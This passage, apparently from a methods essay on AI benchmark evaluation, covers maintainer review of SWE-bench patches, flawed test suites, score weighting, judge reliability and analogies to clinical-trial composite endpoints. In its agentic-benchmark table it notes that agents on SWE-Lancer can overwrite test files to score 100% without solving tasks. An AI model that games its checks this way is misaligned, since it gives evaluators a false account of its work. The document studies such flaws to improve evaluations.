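On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower (standard error 2.7) in maintainer review than on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

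METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, which is considerable with only 47 patches. The 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted and unadjusted gaps together imply that the models' patches averaged about a 58% pass rate on the tests and, before adjustment, a 23% acceptance rate from maintainers. If the true acceptance rate for human patches were 54%, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 15 points, and if it were 80%, the gap would widen to about 29. The gap would disappear only at a rate of about 39%, which is well outside the interval.

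METR sorted the rejections by their main reason: the patch didn't fix the reported problem, broke other code, or had poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style the project doesn't allow. A few rejections had no recorded reason. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches from it that didn't fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

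The study also compared progress over time, but those results are much less certain. Scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly under maintainer review than under the tests, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, scores rose faster under maintainer review. METR treats the slower trend as suggestive at most.

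METR concludes from the 24-point gap that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues. It doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the quality problems. Nor does METR conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

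The review conditions were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automated checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. This departs from the blind procedure described above and, if it had any effect, probably made them more lenient. The study used one benchmark and one way of running the models. All five models are more than a year old as of December 2026, so the study's figures shouldn't be applied to current models.

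### Tests that reject correct work

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and they found only one task where the tests had wrongly failed a patch. But METR hadn't chosen these patches at random, and OpenAI found many more tests that could reject valid work.

OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws.

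| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The `get_annotation` task has the first flaw, and a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the second. The original developers fixed three bugs in a single change, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

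The 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model often failed, as Wu and colleagues also point out. If the reviewers were right, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and any flawed tasks among the other 362 would raise that share.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had earlier given a lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. Brand and Denain hand-checked 40 of 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. To extend this result to the whole benchmark, they assumed that the flaws lay mostly in tasks that few or no systems could solve.

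A high pass rate on a task is weak evidence that its tests are fair, because a model can pass an unfair test from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

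METR's one wrongful failure in 27 tasks and OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks in 138 also conflict less than they seem to, because METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had rejected a good patch, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject one. A test can be unfair to solutions that no model wrote, and a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong.

In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation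 of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

How auditors choose tasks affects which errors they find. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which help find overly strict tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* started from 100 random tasks and found that overly lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. This is another reason to sample both failures and successes, since an evaluator who investigates only surprising failures will find reasons to raise scores, and one who investigates only surprising successes will find reasons to lower them.

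### Checks on actions, files and answers

Similar faults occur in checks that compare a website's final state or match an answer against a reference. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten benchmarks for AI agents. In the checklist, task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the check passes an agent if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven in outcome validity.

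| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Impossible requests count as handled if nothing changes | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Lenient string matching and an untested judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
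| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The benchmarks' developers may have fixed some of these problems since 2025, but the τ-bench result still suggests a simple test for any evaluation. An evaluator can run an agent that does nothing, or returns an empty answer, and see whether it scores above zero. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the do-nothing agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o. An evaluator can also run a known correct solution, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues also recommend. If it fails, the check or the task is broken. Neither test replaces expert review, but each takes minutes and can reveal a fault that affects every system.

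Faults distort a ranking most when they affect some systems more than others. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) compared eleven ways of training a small model to solve mathematics problems that include images. A scoring program looked for familiar patterns to find the final answer in each response, then compared that answer with the reference. The comparison was deterministic, but a correct answer could be marked wrong because the program didn't find it.

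Fu read about 340 scored responses by hand and rechecked the full set of results with a program. One trained model had learned to write answers in the form "Final answer: A. 5.", which the scoring program couldn't read, so the program failed all 141 multiple-choice responses it processed from that model. Other models had learned to give very short answers, and their scores were 19 to 30 points too low. Training had changed how the models wrote as well as how well they solved problems, and the scoring program penalised some of the new styles.

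After the audit, Fu switched to a judge that read each full response without being told which model had produced it. The old and new rankings disagreed on nearly every pair of models. Fu's corrected estimates had predicted the new judge's scores to within about one point, which is some evidence that the judge was right. When the judge scored the same outputs three times, the results differed by about half a point, but that shows only that the judge was consistent.

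Fu overstates one part of the result by blaming the "Final answer" model's low score entirely on a fault in the scoring program. On the 319 problems concerned, the scoring program gave this model 6.9% and the judge gave it 15.7%, still the lowest score of the eleven. The difference is about 28 answers, far fewer than the 141 unreadable ones, because most of those were wrong anyway. An evaluator who finds a faulty check shouldn't assume that everything it rejected was correct.

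In the same project, the training reward required answers to begin with a fixed label. Under that rule, the untrained model got 3.5% of the training problems right. When Fu rescored the same responses for meaning, it got 43.4%. The strict score mostly measured whether the model followed the format, so using it to choose "hard" problems would have selected formatting failures.

In this case a judge appears to have been more accurate than a deterministic program. "Verified" and "proxy" describe how a score relates to the claimed property, so knowing whether a program or a model produced the score isn't enough to assign either label.

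### Whether maintainer review is too subjective

Maintainer review is a flawed standard of truth. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written patches, even though their projects had already merged all of them. Maintainers can be even more arbitrary in ordinary practice. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers closed pull requests because they object to AI-written code on principle, while others gave no reason except that the code looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests in the study without comment.

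*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) similarly concludes, from a manual inspection of 717 pull requests by AI agents, that merge decisions alone can't show how well an agent performed. A project may reject a pull request for reasons unrelated to the code, and 15.4% of the merged ones needed explicit involvement from a reviewer.

METR's design addresses much of this. The maintainers didn't know who wrote each patch, so they couldn't apply a blanket rule against AI-written code unless they guessed correctly. The human patches show how often they rejected work that had once been good enough. METR also had the maintainers estimate how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were rated at least 80% of the way there, so this threshold was much easier to meet. The models' scores on it were still roughly half their test scores, so pickiness about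 finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

The objection is stronger against treating every rejection as a wrongful pass. If the verdict claims only that a patch fixes the bug, a rejection for poor style doesn't count against the tests. Counting only patches that violate the task's requirements can give a much lower error rate than counting every patch a maintainer would reject. Yao and colleagues found that 7.6% of passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified violated the requirements, while METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches. Yao and colleagues also tested a newer model and used a different method, so the choice of standard doesn't explain the whole gap. But an evaluator who quotes either figure as "the error rate of the tests" needs to say what the tests were supposed to establish.

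| Standard | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own tests | The patch does what these tests require | Untested behaviour, and valid solutions that the tests reject |
| New tests based on the task description | The patch violates a particular requirement | Whether a patch that passes them is correct |
| Blind expert review against the task | The patch fixes the reported problem | Whether the project would accept it |
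| Blind maintainer review | These maintainers would accept the patch as submitted | Whether a revised version would be acceptable |

Even the claim about maintainers may not extend beyond the projects in the sample. METR's adjusted gap was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the data can't show whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer.

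## Measuring how much each component moves the result

An evaluator who knows which scorer decided each result can use subtraction to split one system's lead over another into the parts contributed by each component. This is called a margin decomposition. In the running example, A leads B by 50 passes.

| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified tasks (600) | 420 | 450 | −30 |
| Judged tasks (400) | 340 | 260 | +80 |
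| All tasks (1,000) | 760 | 710 | +50 |

Assuming the verified results are right, A deserves its win only if more than 30 of its 80 extra passes on the judged tasks are real. Both leads also carry sampling error. If the tasks are a random sample and the two systems' results are independent, the 95% interval is about 0 to 60 for B's lead on the verified tasks and about 57 to 103 for A's lead on the judged tasks. The verified tasks therefore give only weak evidence that B is better at them.

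With a weighted sum, each component contributes its weight times the difference in scores:

$$y_A - y_B = \sum_i w_i\,(x_{iA} - x_{iB})$$

A system's total is $y$, its score on component $i$ is $x_i$, and that component's stated weight is $w_i$. A's lead is 0.6 × (70 − 75) + 0.4 × (85 − 65) = −3 + 8 = 5 percentage points.

The same method works for a bar, but the evaluator has to choose a target for each component. Applying the 75% bar to each part gives targets of 450 verified passes and 300 judged passes. A scores 70% on the verified tasks, 30 passes short, and 85% on the judged tasks, 40 passes over, so it clears the bar by ten. If the developer instead expected 80% on the verified tasks and 67.5% on the judged ones, the targets would still total 750, but A would be 60 short and 70 over. In either case, A clears the bar only because its surplus on the judged tasks makes up for its shortfall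 on the verified ones. A developer who wouldn't accept that should set a separate bar for each part and require both to be met.

The split between −30 and +80 could occur even if the judge made no mistakes, because the two sets of tasks may test different abilities. If the verified tasks are calculations and the judged tasks are letters to customers, A may simply write better letters. Real leaderboards also diverge. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first on *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, where automated tests grade tasks done in a computer terminal. The same model ranks twelfth on the company's *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, where judges grade long office projects, though several of the entries ahead of it are one model at different settings. Perhaps the judges undervalue Kimi's reports, or perhaps Kimi is better at programming than at writing reports. Distinguishing between these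 explanations requires a second assessment of the same outputs, by a verified check or by people.

### Why stated weights mislead

Component weights set how many points on one component make up for a point lost on another. How much a component separates the systems also depends on how widely their scores on it vary, so its weight is not its share of the influence on the result, though people tend to read it that way. If every system gets the same score on a component, that component can't affect the ranking, whatever its weight.

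*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates this with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, and gives each a weight of one third. In one version, the three scores are uncorrelated, but the publication score has a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1. In another, all three scores have equal variances, but the teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7.

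There are two common ways to measure how much each indicator matters. The effective weight, which psychometricians introduced in the late 1960s, is a component's share of the variation in the total:

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(w_i x_i,\; y)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

Effective weights always add up to 1. The correlation ratio, which Paruolo and colleagues prefer, is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

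The numerator is the variance of the average total at each value of $x_i$. The ratio is the share of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, if $x_i$ were held fixed. When the component and the total are linearly related, the ratio equals their squared correlation. Correlation ratios can add up to more than 1 because the variation that two correlated components share is counted in both ratios.

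| Indicator | Stated weight | Unequal variances: both measures | Correlated: effective weight | Correlated: correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Teaching | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Administration | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

With unequal variances, the dean's rating is mostly a publication count. With the correlation, publications matter least, and a researcher could fairly complain that the equal weights are not equal. (Paruolo and colleagues print 1/63 where the table has 0.11, but their own general formula gives 1/9, and only that value makes the three shares add up to 1.)

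They found similar mismatches in real rankings. The 2008 world university ranking from the *Times Higher Education Supplement* combined six indicators. The last column of the table below rescales the correlation ratios to add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Indicator | Stated weight | Correlation ratio | Rescaled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Survey of recruiters | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
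| Staff-to-student ratio | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per staff member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

The two opinion surveys had half of the stated weight but about 61% of the rescaled influence. The staff-to-student ratio, meant to capture teaching, had less than half of the influence its stated weight implied. Changing the weights may not fix this mismatch. Paruolo and colleagues found that, because the indicators were correlated, no set of positive weights would have produced the importance the developers intended for this ranking and several other indices.

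Recruiters probably admire many of the same universities as academics do, so the recruiter survey's 24% includes variation that the academic survey also explains. Raising a university's recruiter score by ten points, with all else fixed, would add only one point to the total before the final rescaling.

Effective weight is a better measure than the correlation ratio of whether a judge moved a result. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, the judge's score on coding tasks doesn't count toward the headline result, so its effective weight is correctly zero. Its correlation ratio could still be close to 1 if the judge happened to rank the systems as the tests do.

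Paruolo and colleagues object that effective weights can be negative, so they can't be treated as shares of a whole, and that they capture only linear relationships. These objections matter less here. A negative effective weight is useful because it shows that the component tended to run opposite to the final ranking. And when the total is a weighted sum, the weighted components' covariances with the total add up exactly to its variance, even if the components are related non-linearly. Non-linearity matters more when measuring how well a single component predicts the total, as the correlation ratio does.

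### When a verified check stops separating systems

A verified check saturates when almost every system gets nearly full marks. Suppose an evaluation weights a verified check at 0.8 and a judge at 0.2. The systems all score around 98% on the check, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while their judge scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The two scores are uncorrelated.

The check contributes a variance of (0.8 × 1)² = 0.64 to the total, and the judge contributes (0.2 × 10)² = 4. The judge therefore accounts for 4 / 4.64, or about 86%, of the variance. An evaluator could truthfully report that verified checks make up 80% of the score, even though the judge's scores would mostly determine the ranking.

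Correlation between the components changes these figures, but not in an obvious way.

| Correlation between check and judge | Judge's effective weight | Correlation ratio of the check |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 105% | 0.01 |
| 0 | 86% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 72% | 0.90 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the judge still supplies 72% of the variance, but it mostly widens the gaps between systems, and the check alone would have ranked them in nearly the same order. This is probably true of *CLASHarness*, whose judged and programmed checks had a rank correlation of 0.90. At a correlation of −0.5, the two scorers tend to order the systems differently, and the final ranking follows the judge's. An evaluator should therefore report the correlation alongside the effective weight.

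Strong correlations between components also make the choice of weights less important. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the 2009 Human Development Index, which rates countries, the indicators correlated with each other at 0.70 to 0.81. School enrolment had a weight of 11% and income per person had 33%, yet their correlation ratios were nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.84.

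A component can supply most of the variance in scores without affecting whether a system passes a fixed threshold. In the saturated example, the judge has most of the influence over the ranking, but a typical system gets 0.8 × 98 = 78.4 points from the verified check alone. If the threshold is 75, that system passes even with a judge score of zero.

There are several ways to deal with saturation, all with drawbacks. An evaluator could give the check more weight, but restoring its share of the variance to 80% would take weights of about 0.95 for the check and 0.05 for the other component, which would also magnify noise. If a system passes 98% of the check's 500 tasks, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so chance could account for roughly 40% of the variance between systems.

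Removing the easy items is often better. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics problems with checkable answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the company reports results on only 40 of them, after removing 30 that seven leading models had all solved in five out of five attempts. For those seven models, this makes every gap between their scores 1.75 times as large (70/40), which has the same effect on a ranking as multiplying the benchmark's weight by 1.75. However, the subset can understate how far behind a weaker model is, because the model no longer loses points for any removed problems it failed.

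An evaluator could also replace the whole benchmark. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis dropped three older tests from version 4.0 of its index, including a competition mathematics test and a competition coding test. The replacements included GDPval-AA, in which a judge compares documents, spreadsheets and other work products. This probably made the index more informative about current models, but it also replaced tasks that a program can check with tasks that need a judge. Saturation can increase the role of judges both by shrinking the differences on verified checks and by prompting evaluators to replace those checks.

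### From a whole field to one comparison

An effective weight describes a group of systems, but most verdicts compare only two. In the saturated example, suppose system G scores 98 on the check and 70 from the judge, and system H scores 95 and 72. G's lead is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 points. That lead comes entirely from the check, even though the check's effective weight across the field is only 14%.

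The two measures are closely related. The effective weight is equal to

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k} w_i(x_{ij}-x_{ik})(y_j-y_k)}{\sum_{j<k}(y_j-y_k)^2}$$

where $j$ and $k$ run over all pairs of systems. This is an average of the component's share of the margin in each pair, weighted by the square of the margin. A pair ten points apart counts a hundred times as much as a pair one point apart. The effective weight therefore mostly describes lopsided comparisons, which nobody disputes, and says little about the close ones. With only two systems, it reduces to the margin decomposition. In the running example, the effective weight of the judged tasks is 80/50 = 1.6 and that of the verified tasks is −0.6.

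An evaluator who wants to know whether one model really beats another should break down the margin between their scores by component. Effective weights are more useful for designing a benchmark, or for warning readers that a leaderboard depends more on judges than its stated weights suggest.

### A current index that mixes judges and tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a widely quoted ranking of language models. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Grouped by scorer, the benchmarks have the following stated weights.

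| Scorer | Benchmarks | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other programs | Terminal-Bench-Science, Terminal-Bench 4.0, CritPt v2, AutomationBench-AA | 40% |
| A judge that compares each answer with a reference answer | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond | 25% |
| A judge that applies a rubric or compares two outputs | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 20% |
| Tests and a judge with a rubric | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% |

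A judge is involved in 60% of the index, but it is much less likely to err when matching an answer to a reference than when deciding which of two reports has the deeper analysis.

The index's published categories don't show this split, because they group benchmarks by subject. Coding, for example, combines Terminal-Bench, which uses only tests, with FrontierCode, which also uses a judge. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists category scores for individual models. Mistral Large 4's are 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, and their average of 26.05 matches the published total of 26.0. Raschka warns that the parts won't always add up, because the total uses a frozen copy of each model's AA-Briefcase rating while the leaderboard rating can change. It is therefore worth checking that the components reproduce the total before decomposing a published score.

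The choice of scale can also change how much the AA-Briefcase rating moves the index. The rating is an Elo score, calculated from head-to-head results. Before adding it to the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. At a weight of 15%, a lead of 200 Elo points then adds 1.5 points on the 100-point index. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 76% of comparisons. Terminal-Bench-Science has the same stated weight, and a system gains 1.5 points by passing seven more of its 70 tasks. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled the judged benchmark's influence without changing its stated weight.

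In early December 2026, AA-Briefcase ratings ran from 1811 for the leading entry to 1653 for the fifteenth. That difference changes the index by only about 1.2 points, so among the leaders the judged benchmark can do little more than reorder close competitors.

GDPval-AA v2 had more influence than its successor. In version 4.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a weight of 20%, the largest of any benchmark, and used a rotating panel of judges to grade it. Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1818, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1638 and GPT-5.5 had 1531. Under the conversion Artificial Analysis lists for version 4.1.1, every 100 Elo points added one point to the index. The benchmark therefore contributed about 2.9 points to Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 and about 1.1 points to Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5.

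A few days earlier, Artificial Analysis had put Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model. If Fable 5 still led GPT-5.5 by about that much under the version 4.1 weights, more than half of the lead came from one benchmark with a fifth of the total weight. Without that benchmark's contribution, Fable 5 would still have led by about two points.

Scores from version 4.0 allow a rough estimate of the effective weight of the coding category, which relied on tests and had a stated weight of 25%. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the overall scores from early June, and MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026) reproduces the coding scores. Across the nine leading models that appear near the top of both lists, coding has an effective weight of about 28%, close to its stated weight. Adding weaker models could change this estimate.

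This is weak evidence about a single comparison. For example, of the top two models, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 overall by 61.4 to 60.2 but trailed it on coding by 56.7 to 59.1.

| Component | Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5, in index points |
|---|---|
| Coding (25%) | −0.6 |
| Everything else (75%) | +1.8 |
| Total | +1.2 |

Coding had a positive effective weight across the nine models, yet it reduced the top model's lead. This resembles A's lead over B, except that "everything else" here included exact-answer questions as well as judged work, so the 1.8 points can't all be credited to judges. Working out the judges' share would require the two models' scores on each remaining benchmark.

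### Combined outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. Clinical trials often combine several outcomes, such as death, stroke and hospital admission, into one. Serious events are now so rare that a trial of just one kind might need tens of thousands of patients. Counting several kinds makes the trial feasible, but the combined result can depend on the outcome that is easiest to influence.

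*Composite end points and competing risks analysis* (Dayan, Grant and colleagues, 2024) describes the combined outcome used in the TRILUMINATE trial, which tested a procedure that repairs a leaking heart valve through a catheter. The analysis compared patients in pairs, one treated and one not, first on death, then on valve surgery, then on admission for heart failure, and finally on improvement in quality of life. The first outcome on which the two patients differed decided the pair. Treated patients won 1.48 times as many pairs as they lost (95% interval 1.06 to 2.13, p = 0.02).

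Quality of life accounted for most of the difference. The trial found no difference in deaths or in admissions for heart failure. Quality of life came last in the order, but it could decide every pair that the more serious outcomes left tied. Ranking those outcomes first did not give them the most influence, just as an 80% weight does not give a saturated check much influence.

Patients also knew whether they had received the procedure, which could have affected how they answered questions about their health. A six-minute walking test, which is harder to influence, showed no difference between the groups. The improvement may still have been real, since a walking test may miss some of what patients notice, and quality of life is a good reason to have a procedure. But the trial's evidence that the procedure prevents deaths or admissions is much weaker than its evidence that patients felt better.

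The 1.48 also leaves out ties, which made up 40% of pairs. Giving half of the ties to each side lowers the figure to 1.28. Dayan and colleagues show how misleading this can be with an example in which 3 wins, 2 losses and 95 ties give a ratio of 1.5. The same caution applies to AI leaderboards that report win rates after discarding ties.

Some evidence suggests that this pattern is common. Dayan and colleagues cite a finding that trials were more likely to report a significant combined result if the outcome included less objective, more frequent events, such as readmissions or repeat procedures (odds ratio 2.24, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.34). If 30% of trials without such events had significant results, that ratio would mean about 49% of trials with them did. Bias is only one possible explanation. Adding frequent events also gives a trial more statistical power, so some of the extra positive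 results may reflect real effects that a trial with fewer events would have missed.

Margin decomposition also works on clinical trials. *Understanding the Use of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (McCoy, 2018) discusses a trial of older patients with chest pain, in which 49% of those on drugs and 19% of those who had an invasive procedure died, had a heart attack or were admitted to hospital. Hospital admissions made up 76% of the events in the drug group and 36% in the procedure group. If those shares also hold for patients, admissions account for about 37 of the 49 percentage points and 7 of the 19, and so for the entire 30-point difference between the groups. Deaths and heart attacks together account for about 12 points in each group.

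A soft component can dominate the result even when it is measured without bias. McCoy's other example is a double-blind trial of steroids for lung disease. "Treatment failure" within 30 days was less common with steroids (23% against 33%), mainly because fewer patients needed stronger drug treatment. Death rates over six months were similar (8.1% against 9.9%). Blinding makes the difference in treatment failure credible, but that difference doesn't show that steroids reduce the risk of death.

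The number of components in a combined outcome matters less than how often each event occurs. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* (Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou, 2026) took 38 combined outcomes from eight trials of kidney drugs and compared the drug's effect on each with its effect on a hard outcome, either kidney failure or death from heart disease. The number of components had no detectable relationship with how well the two effects agreed. When the hard outcome made up 50% to 75% of events, most combined results were close to the hard result. When it made up less than 25%, the combined outcome understated the drug's effect more often than it overstated it, so soft components don't always exaggerate a treatment's benefit.

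Bellos and colleagues also found several trials in which the result was significant for the combined outcome but not for the hard outcome. In one, EMPA-KIDNEY, the drug reduced the rate of the combined outcome by 28%, while the estimated reduction in deaths from heart disease was 16%, with a 95% interval from a 40% reduction to a 19% increase. This interval includes 28%, so the drug may have reduced both equally. Similarly, if a verified component has too few items to show a significant difference between two systems, a difference in the judge's scores may still be real.

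Combining outcomes can also hide a difference. The EXCEL trial compared stents with bypass surgery for patients with narrowing in a major heart artery. Dayan and colleagues report that after five years the groups did not differ significantly in a combined outcome of death, stroke and heart attack, but the odds of death were 38% higher with stents (95% interval 3% to 85%). The difference in deaths is only suggestive, because the trial's main test was of the combined outcome. An evaluator who examines the components only when one system wins would miss a difference like this, so a verdict that two systems are equally good needs the same analysis.

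## Re-running the evaluation with another judge

Margin decomposition shows how much of a lead came from a judge, but not whether another judge would have produced the same lead. To find out, the evaluator replaces the judge, changes nothing else, and recomputes the verdict.

1. Freeze the systems' outputs and the verified results. New outputs would mix changes in the systems with changes in the judge.
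2. Run the original judge several more times with the same prompt, to see how much the verdict moves on its own.
3. Change one thing at a time: the judge model, the wording of its prompt, or the order in which it sees two answers.
4. Recompute the verdict under the original aggregation rule, and also compute the result on the judged part alone.
5. Report every re-run.

It helps to choose the replacement judges before seeing any of their scores. If someone tries six judges and reports only the two that agreed with the original judge, that agreement doesn't show whether the verdict depends on the choice of judge.

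### Repeating the same judge

A judge can give different answers to an identical prompt. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this in *JudgeSense* for 25 judges on four tasks. They sent each item to a judge four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one, such as asking whether a statement was "accurate" instead of "factually correct". When the wording was identical, judges gave the same answer both times on 63% to 100% of items, depending on the judge and the task. The figure was at least 99% for about a third of the judge-task combinations.

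Rewording the instruction lowered agreement further, by an average of 18.1 percentage points for rating how coherent a summary is, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the response people preferred, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Coherence was the only task with a five-point scale. Merging its ratings into "high" and "low" removed 59% of the further drop in coherence agreement, so a yes-or-no criterion is probably safer than a rating.

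These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves on less than 90% of items, because noise hides the effect of wording. If $p_k$ is the probability that a judge gives answer $k$ to an item under one wording, and $q_k$ is the probability under the other, the expected change in agreement is

$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

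Suppose rewording the prompt lowers the share of outputs that a judge accepts by 20 points. If the judge always gives the same verdict for the same item and wording, its verdict must change on at least a fifth of the items, so agreement drops by at least 20 points. If it instead accepts every item with probability 0.7 under one wording and 0.5 under the other, agreement drops by only 4 points. The systems lose the same number of passes in both cases. An evaluator should therefore compare each system's total passes across re-runs, as well as count the individual judgments that changed.

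The software used to run the judge also affects its reliability. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on coherence dropped from 99.8% to 68.4%. The apparent loss from rewording also shrank, from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the judge was less reliable. Repeats are informative only if they use the same settings as the real evaluation.

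The study includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgment. Once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered important.

### Swapping the order of answers

A judge whose verdicts are perfectly repeatable may still be influenced by which answer comes first. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) gave four small open-weight judges 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the two answers changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the judge.

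The changed verdicts were also less accurate. In a larger set of 534 pairs, a judge's first verdict matched the reference 60% to 69% of the time if it stayed the same after the swap and 47% to 51% if it changed, which is about the same as guessing.

Commercial judges seem steadier. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five on other data and found that they gave the same result in both orders for 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs. At least a tenth of each judge's verdicts therefore still depended on order. If an evaluation always shows the same system first, any preference for the first answer becomes a system-dependent judge error. Randomising the order turns most of that error into noise. Running both orders and recording a tie when they conflict requires twice as many judge calls, but it also shows how many verdicts changed with the order.

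### Replacing only the judged part

Two mixed benchmarks from 2026 replaced the judge while keeping their program-checked scores fixed. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on tasks whose instructions, source text and required answer could each be in English, Spanish or Chinese. An answer succeeded only if it had the right meaning, used the right language and followed the requested format. Programs checked language and format, as well as meaning in one of the three task types. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged meaning in the other two.

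Zhan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 judge the same 32,400 answers that Haiku had judged. The two judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.981, and no model moved more than two places. The study's main conclusion, that the language of the answer matters more than the language of the source text, also held, but the difference between the two effects shrank from 8.4 percentage points to 5.5.

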